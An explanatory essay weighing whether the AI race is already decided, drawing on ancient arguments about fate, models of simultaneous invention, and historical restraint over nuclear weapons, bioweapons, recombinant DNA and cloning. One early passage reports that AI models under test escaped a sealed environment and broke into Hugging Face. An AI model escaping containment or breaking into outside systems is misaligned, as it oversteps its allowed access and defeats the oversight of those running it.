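# Is the AI race already decided? Arguments about inevitability and the pace of AI progress

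## What would it mean for the AI race to be already decided?

The AI race is the competition between companies, and between the United States and China, to build the most capable artificial intelligence first. The best-known American competitors are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Chinese developers have stayed only a few months behind the leading American models, according to *Data-centre slowdown*, an opinion piece in Mint. All of them work on frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability reached so far. Besides skilled people, this work most needs compute, the expensive computing power that trains and runs a model. Fernando Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, puts the cost of pushing the frontier slightly forward at hundreds of billions of dollars.

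People usually describe the goal as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all intellectual work, or as superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Definitions of AGI vary, and a forecast can depend on which one is used. OpenAI defines it as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. *Making AI Inevitable*, by the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), defines it more loosely as AI that matches or surpasses human-level intelligence across a range of tasks. Someone could consistently believe that AGI already exists under the looser definition and is years away under the stricter one.

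Whether anyone can still steer the AI race became an urgent question in the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that AI models under test had escaped a sealed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that "We are now, like, in the singularity", meaning the point at which technological progress moves beyond human control or comprehension. Riemer and Peter (2026) recount both events in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* and think he is wrong. In early September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and within a week, Axios reported, the company announced an "automated research intern". That was a step toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, which then speed it up further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub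 Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, recalls that Altman and Musk quickly endorsed the call and the White House pushed back. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had already said that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Yet several of the people with the most control over the pace of AI were asking for someone to reduce it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, quotes an observer who found "a feeling of inevitability and helplessness" among those who build the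 technology.

### Four claims in one phrase

"Already decided" can mean at least four things. The arrival claim is that advanced AI will come. The timing claim is about when it comes, the winner claim is about who gets it first, and the outcome claim is about whether the result is good or bad. These claims are separate, though people easily confuse them.

Suppose every path open to humanity leads to AGI by 2100, so its arrival is settled. A treaty might still move the date from 2030 to 2060. In those thirty years, today's leading companies could disappear, a different country or group of countries could build AGI first, and safety research could succeed where it would have failed in a rush. In this case, the arrival claim holds and the other three fail.

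Some writers hold such mixed positions. Noah Smith, an economics blogger, argues in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that if AI can reach a threshold of explosive self-improvement, it will, but he thinks the date can move. Halving the rate of progress, for example, might shift the event from 2032 to 2037. Borretti holds nearly the reverse view, that superintelligence would ruin humanity if it came but doesn't have to come. The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also states a certain outcome that depends on a condition that may never be met. Claims about who would win can be conditional too, just as someone can be confident which of two climbers would reach a summit first without knowing whether either will set out.

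A politician who says that the United States must race because China might pull ahead is implying that the winner is still undecided. If the winner were settled, racing could not change the outcome.

### Probable, predictable, unavoidable

A second confusion is to treat a likely outcome as a decided one. Fisher and Severini divide those who expect AI to transform society into a "strong" camp, which considers the transformation inevitable, and a "weak" camp, which considers it likely. Their example of the weak camp is the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a 2009 paper, he made the prospect depend on current technological trends continuing and superintelligence being technically possible. He thought both conditions were likely but neither was guaranteed. His claim about probability leaves open whether people could stop the trends if they tried.

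An outcome can be predictable even when people could still change it. A neighbour can predict with near certainty that a baker will open her shop at seven tomorrow because he knows what she will choose, but she could still stay in bed. Conversely, nobody can prevent the next large earthquake in California, though nobody can predict the day it will happen either. So if a forecaster extends a trend line in AI and turns out to be right, that shows the companies' behaviour was predictable, but it is no evidence about whether they could have behaved otherwise.

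The step from "it will happen" to "it will happen whatever we do" is very old, and ancient philosophers had a name for it. Cicero, in *De Fato*, a dialogue of 44 BC, sets out what the Greeks called the Idle Argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. It concerns a sick person wondering whether to send for a doctor:

1. Either it is fated that you will recover, or it is fated that you will not.
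2. If it is fated that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. If it is fated that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero adds that the argument can be made without the word "fate", by supposing instead that the statement "you will recover" has always been true or always false.

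Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, believed that fate governs every event, but he rejected the argument because of the phrase "whether or not". He said that some outcomes, which he called simple, occur no matter what anyone does, while others are fated together with the acts that bring them about. His term for such pairs is usually translated as "co-fated". If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, he is equally fated to sleep with his wife, and it would be absurd to say that he will have the son whether or not he sleeps with her. Milo cannot wrestle at Olympia without an opponent, even if he is fated to wrestle there. In the same way, the patient may be fated to recover by calling the doctor. Steps 2 and 3 are therefore unsupported, since the fact that a patient will recover does not show that the recovery would have happened without treatment.

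The reply separates two doctrines. Determinism is the view that earlier causes fix everything that happens, including human choices. Fatalism is the view that an outcome will occur whatever anyone does. Determinism does not imply fatalism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* explains, "if I don't seek treatment, I will die" can be true even if prior causes have determined that I will seek treatment. Carneades, a sceptic of the following century, objected that if prior causes fix our actions, then nothing is in our power. That dispute about free will continues, but we can ask whether a treaty would delay AGI without resolving it, just as a doctor can ask whether a drug works.

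Cicero's example of a simple outcome was that Socrates will die on a certain day. Tim O'Keefe (2024) points out in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* that this is a poor choice, because the day depends on what Socrates does. The simple outcome is that he will die at some time. People make a very similar mistake in arguments about AI.

Applied to AI, the Idle Argument is that if AGI is coming, it will come whether or not governments act, and if it isn't coming, there is nothing to act on. The same reply applies. AGI's arrival may be co-fated with human choices, meaning that it is coming because companies keep choosing to pay for it and governments keep choosing to let them. Or it may be a simple outcome, one that would happen by some other route if any given group of people refused, and logic alone can't determine which.

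### A test of room for choice

What is needed is a way to compare outcomes by how much they depend on what people do. Take an outcome O and the set of actions that some actor could feasibly take. For each action a, let P(O | a) be the probability of O if the actor takes a. The outcome is settled, for that actor, to the degree that P(O | a) barely changes across the whole set. The room for choice is the largest of these probabilities minus the smallest:

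room for choice = max P(O | a) − min P(O | a), taken over all feasible actions a

A value of 0 means nothing the actor can do makes a difference, and 1 means the actor can ensure the outcome or rule it out.

Here is an example with two actions, continuing the race and agreeing on a treaty to restrain it. The numbers are invented only to show the arithmetic.

| Outcome | Under a race | Under a treaty | Room for choice |
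|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2030 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| AGI by 2100 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

On these figures, it is close to right to say both that AGI is almost bound to come this century and that we can still decide whether it comes this decade. The treaty lowers the probability of AGI by 2030 by 0.40. Of that, 0.30 moves to the years 2031 to 2100, where the probability rises from 0.45 to 0.75, and the remaining 0.10 moves past the end of the century or to never. The treaty therefore mostly delays AGI, but it also triples the chance of getting through the century without it, from 5% to 15%, which will matter a good deal to a person who expects AGI to be a catastrophe.

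P(O | a) has to mean the probability of O if the actor were to do a, which can differ from how often O happens in cases where actors did a. People who call a doctor are on average sicker than people who don't, so they may die more often even though doctors help. Likewise, governments might sign a treaty only once AGI looked very close, and comparing cases with and without a treaty would then make treaties look useless or harmful.

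The outcome can still be uncertain when the range is small. If the probability that AGI turns out well were 0.5 under every feasible action, no choice would change that probability, but the outcome would remain unknown. People who call the race decided generally make the stronger claim that the probability is close to 0 or 1 and stays there under every feasible action.

The answer also depends on whose actions we consider. Imagine (again with invented numbers) that any of five companies could build AGI by 2035. If one stops, the probability of AGI by then might fall from 0.80 to 0.79. If all five stop, it might fall to 0.30. Each company could truthfully say that stopping on its own would change almost nothing, even though all five stopping would change a lot. Much of the talk about inevitability seems to conclude that restraint changes nothing because one company's restraint would change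 almost nothing.

The hardest word in the definition is "feasible". Adding an action to the set can widen the range but never narrow it, so the answer depends largely on which actions count as feasible. Much of the disagreement in the 2026 debate is about this. A slowdown lowers the rate of frontier development, while a pause stops some stated part of it for a time. Amodei, having asked for a slowdown in September, wrote at the end of November that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable". Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the line and answers that the best course is to pause as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. A pause that is feasible but undesirable still belongs in the set, because rejecting it is a choice. Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake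 of safety*, uses the term "capability restraint" for the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. That ability can be weak now and stronger later, so the set of feasible actions can change.

Believing that an outcome is inevitable may itself reduce the number of outcomes that remain possible. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue that rival camps, from those who fear extinction to those who want AI developed without restraint, each present the technology's path as predetermined and so narrow the range of policies that governments consider. They base this on a close reading of one manifesto-style text per camp, which is good evidence of how the camps talk but much weaker evidence of how governments respond. The mechanism is still plausible, since an official who thinks a treaty is impossible is unlikely to try to draft one.

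### Inevitable by when?

The two rows of the table differ only in their date, and the date is what Borretti finds missing from most talk of inevitability. Without one, he argues, the word covers the entire future of humanity, and over that span almost anything will happen; human extinction is "inevitable" too, if only because of thermodynamics. He proposes to write "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years. To call AGI 5-inevitable is to claim that it will exist within five years whatever anyone does. This can be checked, at least in principle, and it is much harder to defend than the undated version. Borretti himself thinks that the near-term claims are false, mainly because so few companies and only two countries are in the race. (That shows how few parties would have to agree to stop. It doesn't show that they would.)

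Leaving out the date invites a bad inference. Someone observes that humans are unlikely to be the dominant intelligence a million years from now, and concludes that we should build superintelligence today. Borretti compares this to reasoning that since I am going to die someday, I may as well die now. Similarly, the table's 0.85 chance of AGI by 2100 under a treaty is no reason to give up the treaty's effect on the chance of AGI by 2030.

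There are respectable arguments for building AI sooner that don't depend on AI being inevitable. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. That is a reason to want medical progress early, and it has force because the date can move. An executive who reasons "it is coming anyway, so we had better build it first and build it well" must also believe that her company can affect who wins, that its winning would improve the outcome, and that joining the race does not bring the date forward by enough to cancel the gain. Each of these beliefs can be true or false even if AI is certain to arrive.

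The late novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and, in a 2025 essay, the AI start-up Mechanize all say that the arrival of transformative AI is inevitable. Noah Smith of Noahpinion agrees, but only if an intelligence explosion is possible. Borretti denies that it is inevitable, as does James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities whose essay is excerpted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* The position of Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, is less clear. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and, in the same post, urged his industry to rethink the assumption that it is inevitable.

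## Do technologies arrive whatever people decide?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend a strong version, arguing that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses. They compare civilisation to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. The three run Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers. They therefore have a commercial interest in persuading readers that resistance is pointless, which is a reason to check their argument carefully but doesn't make it wrong.

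### The case from convergence

Inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before somebody had learned to grind lenses. Barnett and colleagues add that once the prerequisites exist, the invention follows quickly, and often several people make it independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found that they could smelt aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran his jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in England in April. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876.

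Societies that have never met also develop similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigated farming, street grids, currency, tax officials and a standing army in a civilisation that had developed apart from his own for more than 10,000 years.

Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They expect full automation to come next. Even with better vacuum cleaners, they argue, every room still needs a cleaner, whereas a factory can make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms on their own. They think full automation has this advantage in virtually every job, so systems that assist workers will eventually lose out to systems that replace them, and any country that refuses to use such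 replacements will fall behind.

They concede that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology of this kind, so they leave open when it will arrive. But they deny that people can forgo it altogether when it offers a large and quick advantage. That claim has to be tested against the history of bans and moratoria.

Few people dispute that inventions depend on earlier ones. An article in the magazine Asterisk describes a database that puts more than 1,550 technologies on a timeline, from stone tools to robotaxis, with over 1,700 links between them. Its compiler recorded a link wherever a source described one invention as growing out of another, so the database illustrates dependence more than it tests it. But it also includes the hourglass, a counterexample to the claim that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites exist. An hourglass needs blown glass, which people in the Middle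 East were making about 2,000 years ago. The principle was older still, since Egyptians had water clocks at least 3,500 years ago. Yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338. Perhaps some further prerequisite was missing, such as demand for a portable timer. But if we can explain every delay by adding a prerequisite afterwards, no evidence could ever show the claim to be false.

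### What simultaneous invention proves

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of discoveries from 1420 to 1901 that more than one person had made independently. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, a chapter of his book *What Technology Wants*, quotes their question: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" The question applies only once somebody has built railroads and electric motors.

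The sociologist Robert Merton went further, arguing that even a discovery with only one discoverer would have had more if the news of it hadn't led rivals to drop their work. Although this seems to make the theory immune to evidence, it has some independent support. In 1974 Warren Hagstrom asked 1,718 American academic scientists whether anyone had beaten them to a result. According to Kelly, 46% said it had happened once or twice and 16% three times or more.

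The Second World War offers a better test, because secrecy kept the competing teams apart. The historian Spencer Weart found that six teams, in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States, independently worked out the four-factor formula, which lets engineers calculate the critical mass for a nuclear chain reaction. Kelly concludes that the formula was inevitable at that time. But four of the teams treated it as mere theory. The other two built it into their experiments, and only one of those made a bomb during the war.

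Kelly himself makes a similar distinction between the general concept of an invention, which he thinks is inevitable, and its particular form, which he thinks depends on people, money and luck. Historians have counted 23 inventors of incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison, so somebody was going to make an electric bulb, but it didn't have to be oval with a coil of tungsten inside.

Kelly's evidence from prehistory is weaker than it looks. He used the archaeologist John Troeng's list of 53 inventions made independently in three regions of the world. Working with a statistician, he found that the order of invention in the three regions correlated at 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. Adding the Americas lowered the figure to 0.85. Some of this order is unavoidable, since nobody can weave cloth without thread, but Kelly sees no obvious reason why rock art always came before sewing.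 However, the list includes only inventions that all three regions made, so an invention made in just one of them could not count against convergence. Only 22 of the 53 also appeared in the Americas. The correlation also doesn't measure timing, because two regions can follow the same sequence thousands of years apart.

### One inventor or all of them

A simple probability model shows how much we can infer from simultaneous invention. Suppose that many teams independently try to make a discovery, each with a small chance of success. The number that succeed then approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on λ (lambda), the average number of successes. The probability of exactly k successes is e^(−λ)λ^k/k!. The probability of no successes is therefore e^(−λ), and the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ).

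| λ | Nobody succeeds | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 0.3 | 74% | 22% | 4% |

If 1,000 teams each have a 0.3% chance of making the discovery within ten years, the expected number of discoveries, λ, is 3, and the chance that at least one team succeeds is 95%. If one team gives up, that chance falls by less than 0.02 of a percentage point. If 900 teams give up, λ drops to 0.3 and the chance falls to 26%. Simultaneous invention is good evidence that any one inventor is replaceable, but not that all of them are, because λ depends on how many people someone is willing to fund.

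The psychologist Dean Simonton applied this model to real discoveries. He combined Ogburn and Thomas's list with several others to get 1,546 cases, then counted how many discoveries had two independent discoverers, how many had three, and so on. Kelly reports that the counts fitted a Poisson distribution, and takes this to mean that chance largely determined who discovered what.

The same model also implies that some discoveries were missed. No catalogue can list them, but we can estimate how many there were. In a Poisson distribution, the ratio of discoveries made twice to discoveries made three times is 3/λ. If a catalogue listed three discoveries made twice for every one made three times, λ would be 1, and 37% of the discoveries within reach would have gone unmade in that period. A historian who looked only at the catalogue would see many discoveries made more than once and might conclude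 that every discovery is made once it is within reach.

Most of the missed discoveries are made later. If the effort continues at the lower level, λ builds up with time, so the 100 remaining teams reach a 95% chance of success after a century instead of a decade. The average wait rises from about three years to about 33. Gregor Mendel's work on heredity is a real example. Biologists ignored it for 35 years after 1865, and then three of them independently rediscovered it within a few years of one another. Cutting the effort therefore mainly delays a discovery and has much less effect on whether it is eventually made, unless the effort falls to zero and stays there.

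The model fits frontier AI rather badly, for two reasons. First, it assumes many teams, but only a handful of companies can afford to train a frontier model. The inventor Danny Hillis told Kelly that tens of thousands of people may think of an invention at the same moment, but fewer than one in ten of them imagine how to do it, and the number falls by another factor of about ten at each later stage. Most of the famous simultaneous inventions came from work that one person or a small laboratory could pay for, whereas training a frontier model is one of the expensive later stages that few reach. Second, the model assumes that the teams succeed or fail independently. The leading AI companies use similar methods, so if those methods stop short of AGI, they may all fail together. This makes it more likely that nobody succeeds by a given date than if their chances were independent.

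### Completion and competition

In *The Future of Humanity*, Nick Bostrom (2009) states the long-run version of determinism more carefully than most. His Technological Completion Conjecture holds that, unless research more or less stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that any possible technology could give them. He argues that even if nobody funds the direct route to a capability, people may reach it indirectly, or general progress may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. In the Poisson example, this could mean that the number of teams stays small while each team's chance of success keeps rising.

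Bostrom points out two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach. Or people might be able to develop something but never do so, even though research in general continues. A lasting worldwide refusal to build superintelligence would be an example. So the conjecture can't be used to prove that such a refusal would fail, because it is true only if no such refusal lasts.

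The conjecture also includes no timeline. Bostrom allows that if history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might happen at a different time or not at all. He also allows that the consequences of a capability depend on the order in which technologies arrive and on how people use them. Someone could accept the conjecture and still think that nearly every question worth arguing about in AI policy is open.

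The political scientist Allan Dafoe argues that competition can make people develop a technology that many of them don't want. He made the argument in a 2015 paper on technological determinism and restated it in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. Historians who opposed determinism used to say that technology merely opens a door. Dafoe agrees, and adds that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Most groups may ignore a new technology, but if one group adopts it and gains an advantage, the others must adopt it too or lose resources to that group. This can happen even if nobody wants the result, and it doesn't require technology to have a will of its own.

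This is a better argument than the list of coincidences, because it gives a cause. It also implies that the pressure to adopt a technology should weaken if there are no rivals, if the technology gives adopters no real advantage, or if the rivals can agree to leave it alone. Whether the AI companies and their governments could agree is a question for game theory. The pressure also begins only once the technology exists. It explains why others would copy the first company to replace its workers with AI, but someone still has to pay to develop AI that can do the work, perhaps because they expect such an advantage.

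In the same interview, Dafoe describes an old disagreement among scholars of technology. Those who study inventions up close find dead ends, rival designs and people making decisions, and they conclude that nothing had to turn out as it did. He thinks their methods are good for explaining things like the shape of the bicycle, but poorly suited to explaining why transport has kept getting faster for centuries. A trend can be stable even though each step in it could have gone differently.

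### Wheels, concrete and solar panels

The most detailed reply to Mechanize is Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism*. The title compares Mechanize's essay to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved. Drago runs an AI company too, Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to serve individual users rather than replace them, so both sides have a commercial interest in the debate.

Drago begins with the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues list among the inventions that separate civilisations converged on. Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but had no carts. Drago disputes the usual explanation, that they lacked suitable draught animals. He points out that people can push a cart or wheelbarrow themselves, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded them instead of harnessing them. His other examples include Roman concrete, whose recipe was lost for nearly two thousand years,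 and the state, which large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never invented.

These cases refute the claim that every society develops the same technologies on the same schedule, but they are weaker evidence about AI. Mesoamerica could go without carts for centuries partly because no neighbour had them. AI companies publish papers, hire one another's staff and watch one another's products, so a single success would spread quickly. One society's failure to invent a technology is unlikely to keep it out if another society can invent and sell it.

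Drago's charge that the theory is unfalsifiable is harder to answer. If a society doesn't use the wheel, the determinist can reply that it will in the end, or that the wheel must not have been much use there. Barnett and colleagues say that technologies with a large and quick advantage always get built. If "large" means only "large enough that somebody built it", this is true by definition. They could make the claim testable by stating in advance how big the advantage must be and how many years the world has to build the technology. A technology that met the standard and remained unbuilt at the deadline would then prove them wrong. Their essay sets no such standard, though it comes close when it explains the absence of human cloning by saying that cloning would take decades or even centuries to bring a competitive advantage.

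His positive example is renewable energy. Wind and solar could not compete with coal at first, but governments subsidised them, manufacturers learned by producing more, and costs fell until renewables could compete. Drago calls this differential technological development, which means deliberately speeding up some technologies relative to others. He wants the same for AI that augments workers instead of replacing them. He expects such tools to have more customers and therefore to improve faster. But he warns that the chance may pass, because people who have lost their jobs to AI will have less money to spend on tools that help them compete.

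Drago's comparison supports only part of his argument. Subsidies gave the world an alternative to coal, but they didn't stop anyone from developing coal. For the parallel to hold, a human with an AI tool would have to stay competitive with an AI working alone, at least on enough tasks to matter. Drago admits he can't guarantee this. Part of his case also rests on how poorly autonomous agents performed in 2025, which is weak evidence about agents a year later.

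In Kelly's terms, Barnett and colleagues treat AI that replaces workers as a concept, like the electric light bulb, that people will reach by one route or another, while Drago treats it more as a form, like the tungsten coil, which is one of several designs that could do the job. The room-cleaning example supports Mechanize's view if autonomous systems become cheap and reliable across the board. It shows what buyers would prefer once such systems are on sale, but not that developers will succeed in making them or that governments will let them be sold.

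### Small groups and different paths

Another reason to doubt convergence is that influence over history is very uneven. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A different officer might have reported an attack. If influence follows a power law, in which a few people and moments account for most of the effect, small differences at those moments could send history in very different directions.

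Petrov's case is strong evidence that one person can affect whether a catastrophe happens, but it is no evidence that one person could have kept nuclear weapons from existing. Small differences also don't always grow. Dafoe notes that the economies of Germany and Japan, devastated in the Second World War, rebounded in under a decade and returned to their pre-war growth paths. The Poisson example suggests that whether small differences would grow in AI development depends on λ. If hundreds of teams are close to a result, no individual matters much to its arrival. But if only three or four companies are able to try, a few executives could change the date by years, and they could affect how safely the work is done even if the date were fixed.

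Someone can also accept most of the determinism but reject the advice that comes with it. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, claims to be more of a technological determinist than most people, and believes that how a society produces things largely shapes its politics. This belief worries Keller, who sees no good reason to expect governments to treat their citizens well if they no longer need those citizens' labour, and who finds only a short list of hopes on this point in the Mechanize essay.

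Keller also argues that how an outcome comes about matters even when the outcome is inevitable. Britain was always going to lose its empire, but its colonies became independent in very different ways. America left early and by war, Canada and Australia left slowly and peacefully, and India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Similarly, faster automation gives society less time to prepare, and Mechanize would have to weigh that harm against the benefits. Keller admits that delay also harms people, such as those who die because a technology came too late, and opposes a unilateral halt to American AI progress. But weighing the harms and benefits of speed only makes sense if people can affect it.

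### Was deep learning an accident?

Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, is a useful test because luck seems to have played a part in its history. The researchers who made it a success around 2012 used graphics chips that manufacturers had developed mainly for video games. OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by wealthy donors who expected no return. Drago adds Google's decision to publish the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and the release of ChatGPT, which most people at OpenAI did not expect to succeed. He says these choices put us decades closer to general intelligence, and points out that experts' estimates of how long it will take have shrunk tenfold since 2020.

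The shrinking estimates can't establish that, because experts would also have cut their estimates if AGI had been close all along and they had only just noticed. We need to ask what would have happened without each piece of luck. Without video games, engineers and film studios would still have wanted chips that do many calculations at once, but the market would have been smaller, and the chips would probably have come later and cost more. If Google had kept the transformer secret, other groups working on the same problems would probably have found it or something that did the same job. Without its donors, OpenAI might never have existed, and its rivals might have felt less pressure to release a chatbot.

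In each case the most likely difference is a delay, and nobody can say with confidence how long. As a rough comparison, Kelly quotes Einstein's biographer Walter Isaacson, who thought that someone else would have arrived at relativity, "but not for at least ten years or more". A delay of that size could have a large effect on the chance of AGI by 2030, but would have little effect on the chance of AGI by 2100.

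The form of AI seems more accidental than its arrival. Google published the transformer, so companies in the United States and China could both build on it. The leading systems learned largely from human writing, and private companies own most of them. If events had happened in a different order, a government laboratory might have developed the technology in secret, or chatbots might have come after narrower scientific tools. Such differences would affect who controls the technology and how much the public knows about it, even if AGI arrived in the same year.

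In 2012 a few researchers could use chips whose development gamers had already paid for. Now companies have to raise hundreds of billions of dollars specifically for AI, and a few dozen executives, investors and officials can withhold that money.

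## Have societies held back technologies that offered a large advantage?

Critics of inevitability point to technologies that people could have built but didn't, or could have used far more than they do. Barnett and colleagues respond to two common examples. Regulation nearly ended nuclear power in the United States, but Americans could burn coal, oil or gas instead at little extra cost. Human cloning, they argue, is not a real test because its benefits arrive too slowly and it has been feasible for only about one generation. They conclude that restraint works only where a substitute exists or the advantage is slow to appear, and that neither is true of AI.

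We can test this hypothesis with historical cases. The strongest evidence against it would be a technology that offered a large, fast advantage and had no substitute, but that capable countries or companies did not pursue.

### Nuclear weapons

Barnett and colleagues propose nuclear weapons as the proper test because they are far more powerful than conventional weapons. They think this power helps explain why many countries built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to limit their spread. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, also feared that many countries would get them. Four countries had the bomb in March 1963, and he thought ten might have it by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25 nuclear-armed countries.

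The actual number of nuclear-armed states in 1975 was about seven, counting Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, puts the number at nine today. The usual comparison with Kennedy's figure somewhat exaggerates the success, because he was arguing for a test ban and had reason to stress the danger. A Defense Department memo from earlier in the year he spoke had predicted only eight newcomers, for a total of twelve, which was still too high.

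Lack of ability doesn't explain the gap. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, the knowledge soon stopped being secret, countries with resources as modest as Pakistan's and North Korea's could use it, and about two dozen countries keep some of the capacity to build nuclear weapons in case they later want them. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), estimates that states began or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

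Countries have forgone nuclear weapons for different reasons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 now has 191 members, the Taipei Times (2024) reports, and all but five of them promised not to develop nuclear weapons. West Germany, Japan and South Korea had American protection, which was something of a substitute. South Africa dismantled a small arsenal voluntarily, while other countries coerced Iraq, Libya and Syria into ending their programs, according to Brookings' *Will Putin’s invasion spur nuclear proliferation?* In June 2025, Israel and the United States used military force to keep Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons, according to the Belfer Center.

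So the hypothesis fails as a prediction about individual countries, since dozens went without a weapon of unmatched power. It does better as a prediction about the world as a whole, because the strongest military powers all kept their weapons and the restraint began only after a country had built and used the bomb. An AI agreement that achieved as much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty would limit how many countries had AGI, but it wouldn't prevent the first one from getting it.

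In *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (The Guardian, 2025), the journalist Garrison Lovely questions whether even the first atomic bomb was inevitable. He points out that the United States built it in the mistaken belief that Germany was ahead. He quotes the historian Philip Zelikow, who says it is unclear when, or possibly even if, anyone would have built a bomb had the Americans not done so during the war. A long delay is plausible because the project was enormously expensive, but physicists in four countries had independently worked out how to calculate a critical mass, so it is harder to believe that nobody would ever have built one.

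The restraint also has to be maintained. Warheads have fallen to less than a fifth of their 1986 peak, and Lovely credits international agreements with most of that fall. But SIPRI expects the total, about 12,187 in January 2026, to start rising again. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and in May a third consecutive Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference ended without agreement on a final document.

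### Biological weapons

The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, banned developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Nate Sharpe uses the convention as an example of restraint but admits that it was a relatively easy choice. Nobody stood to make money from germ weapons, and governments had more effective ways to kill people.

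The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly broke it. It used a civilian organisation called Biopreparat as cover for a network of institutes and factories that employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 60 people, the government blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992. The convention had no inspectors, so a large state could cheat for almost two decades.

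This is an alarming precedent for any AI treaty without inspections. Yet the American government suspected the cheating and didn't restart its own programme. If competition always forced rivals to copy one another, it would have done so. The most likely reason it didn't is that it already had nuclear weapons, as Barnett and colleagues would argue.

### Genes and clones

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, DNA spliced together from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. The moratorium lasted about seven months, until researchers meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 agreed to replace it with rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US government issued guidelines the following year. By 1978 scientists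 working with the new company Genentech had made human insulin in bacteria.

Scientists therefore paused a very valuable technology before it had hurt anyone. But the pause lasted months, in a young field with few commercial interests, and they always meant to continue. Barnett and colleagues can accept this, because they acknowledge that people can delay or regulate a technology.

Human cloning is a stronger case because the restraint has lasted. Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, and there is still no confirmed human clone. Germline editing, which changes genes that a child will pass on, has a more mixed record. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in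 prison. One researcher with a modest budget was able to break the norm, but China did not race to exploit his lead.

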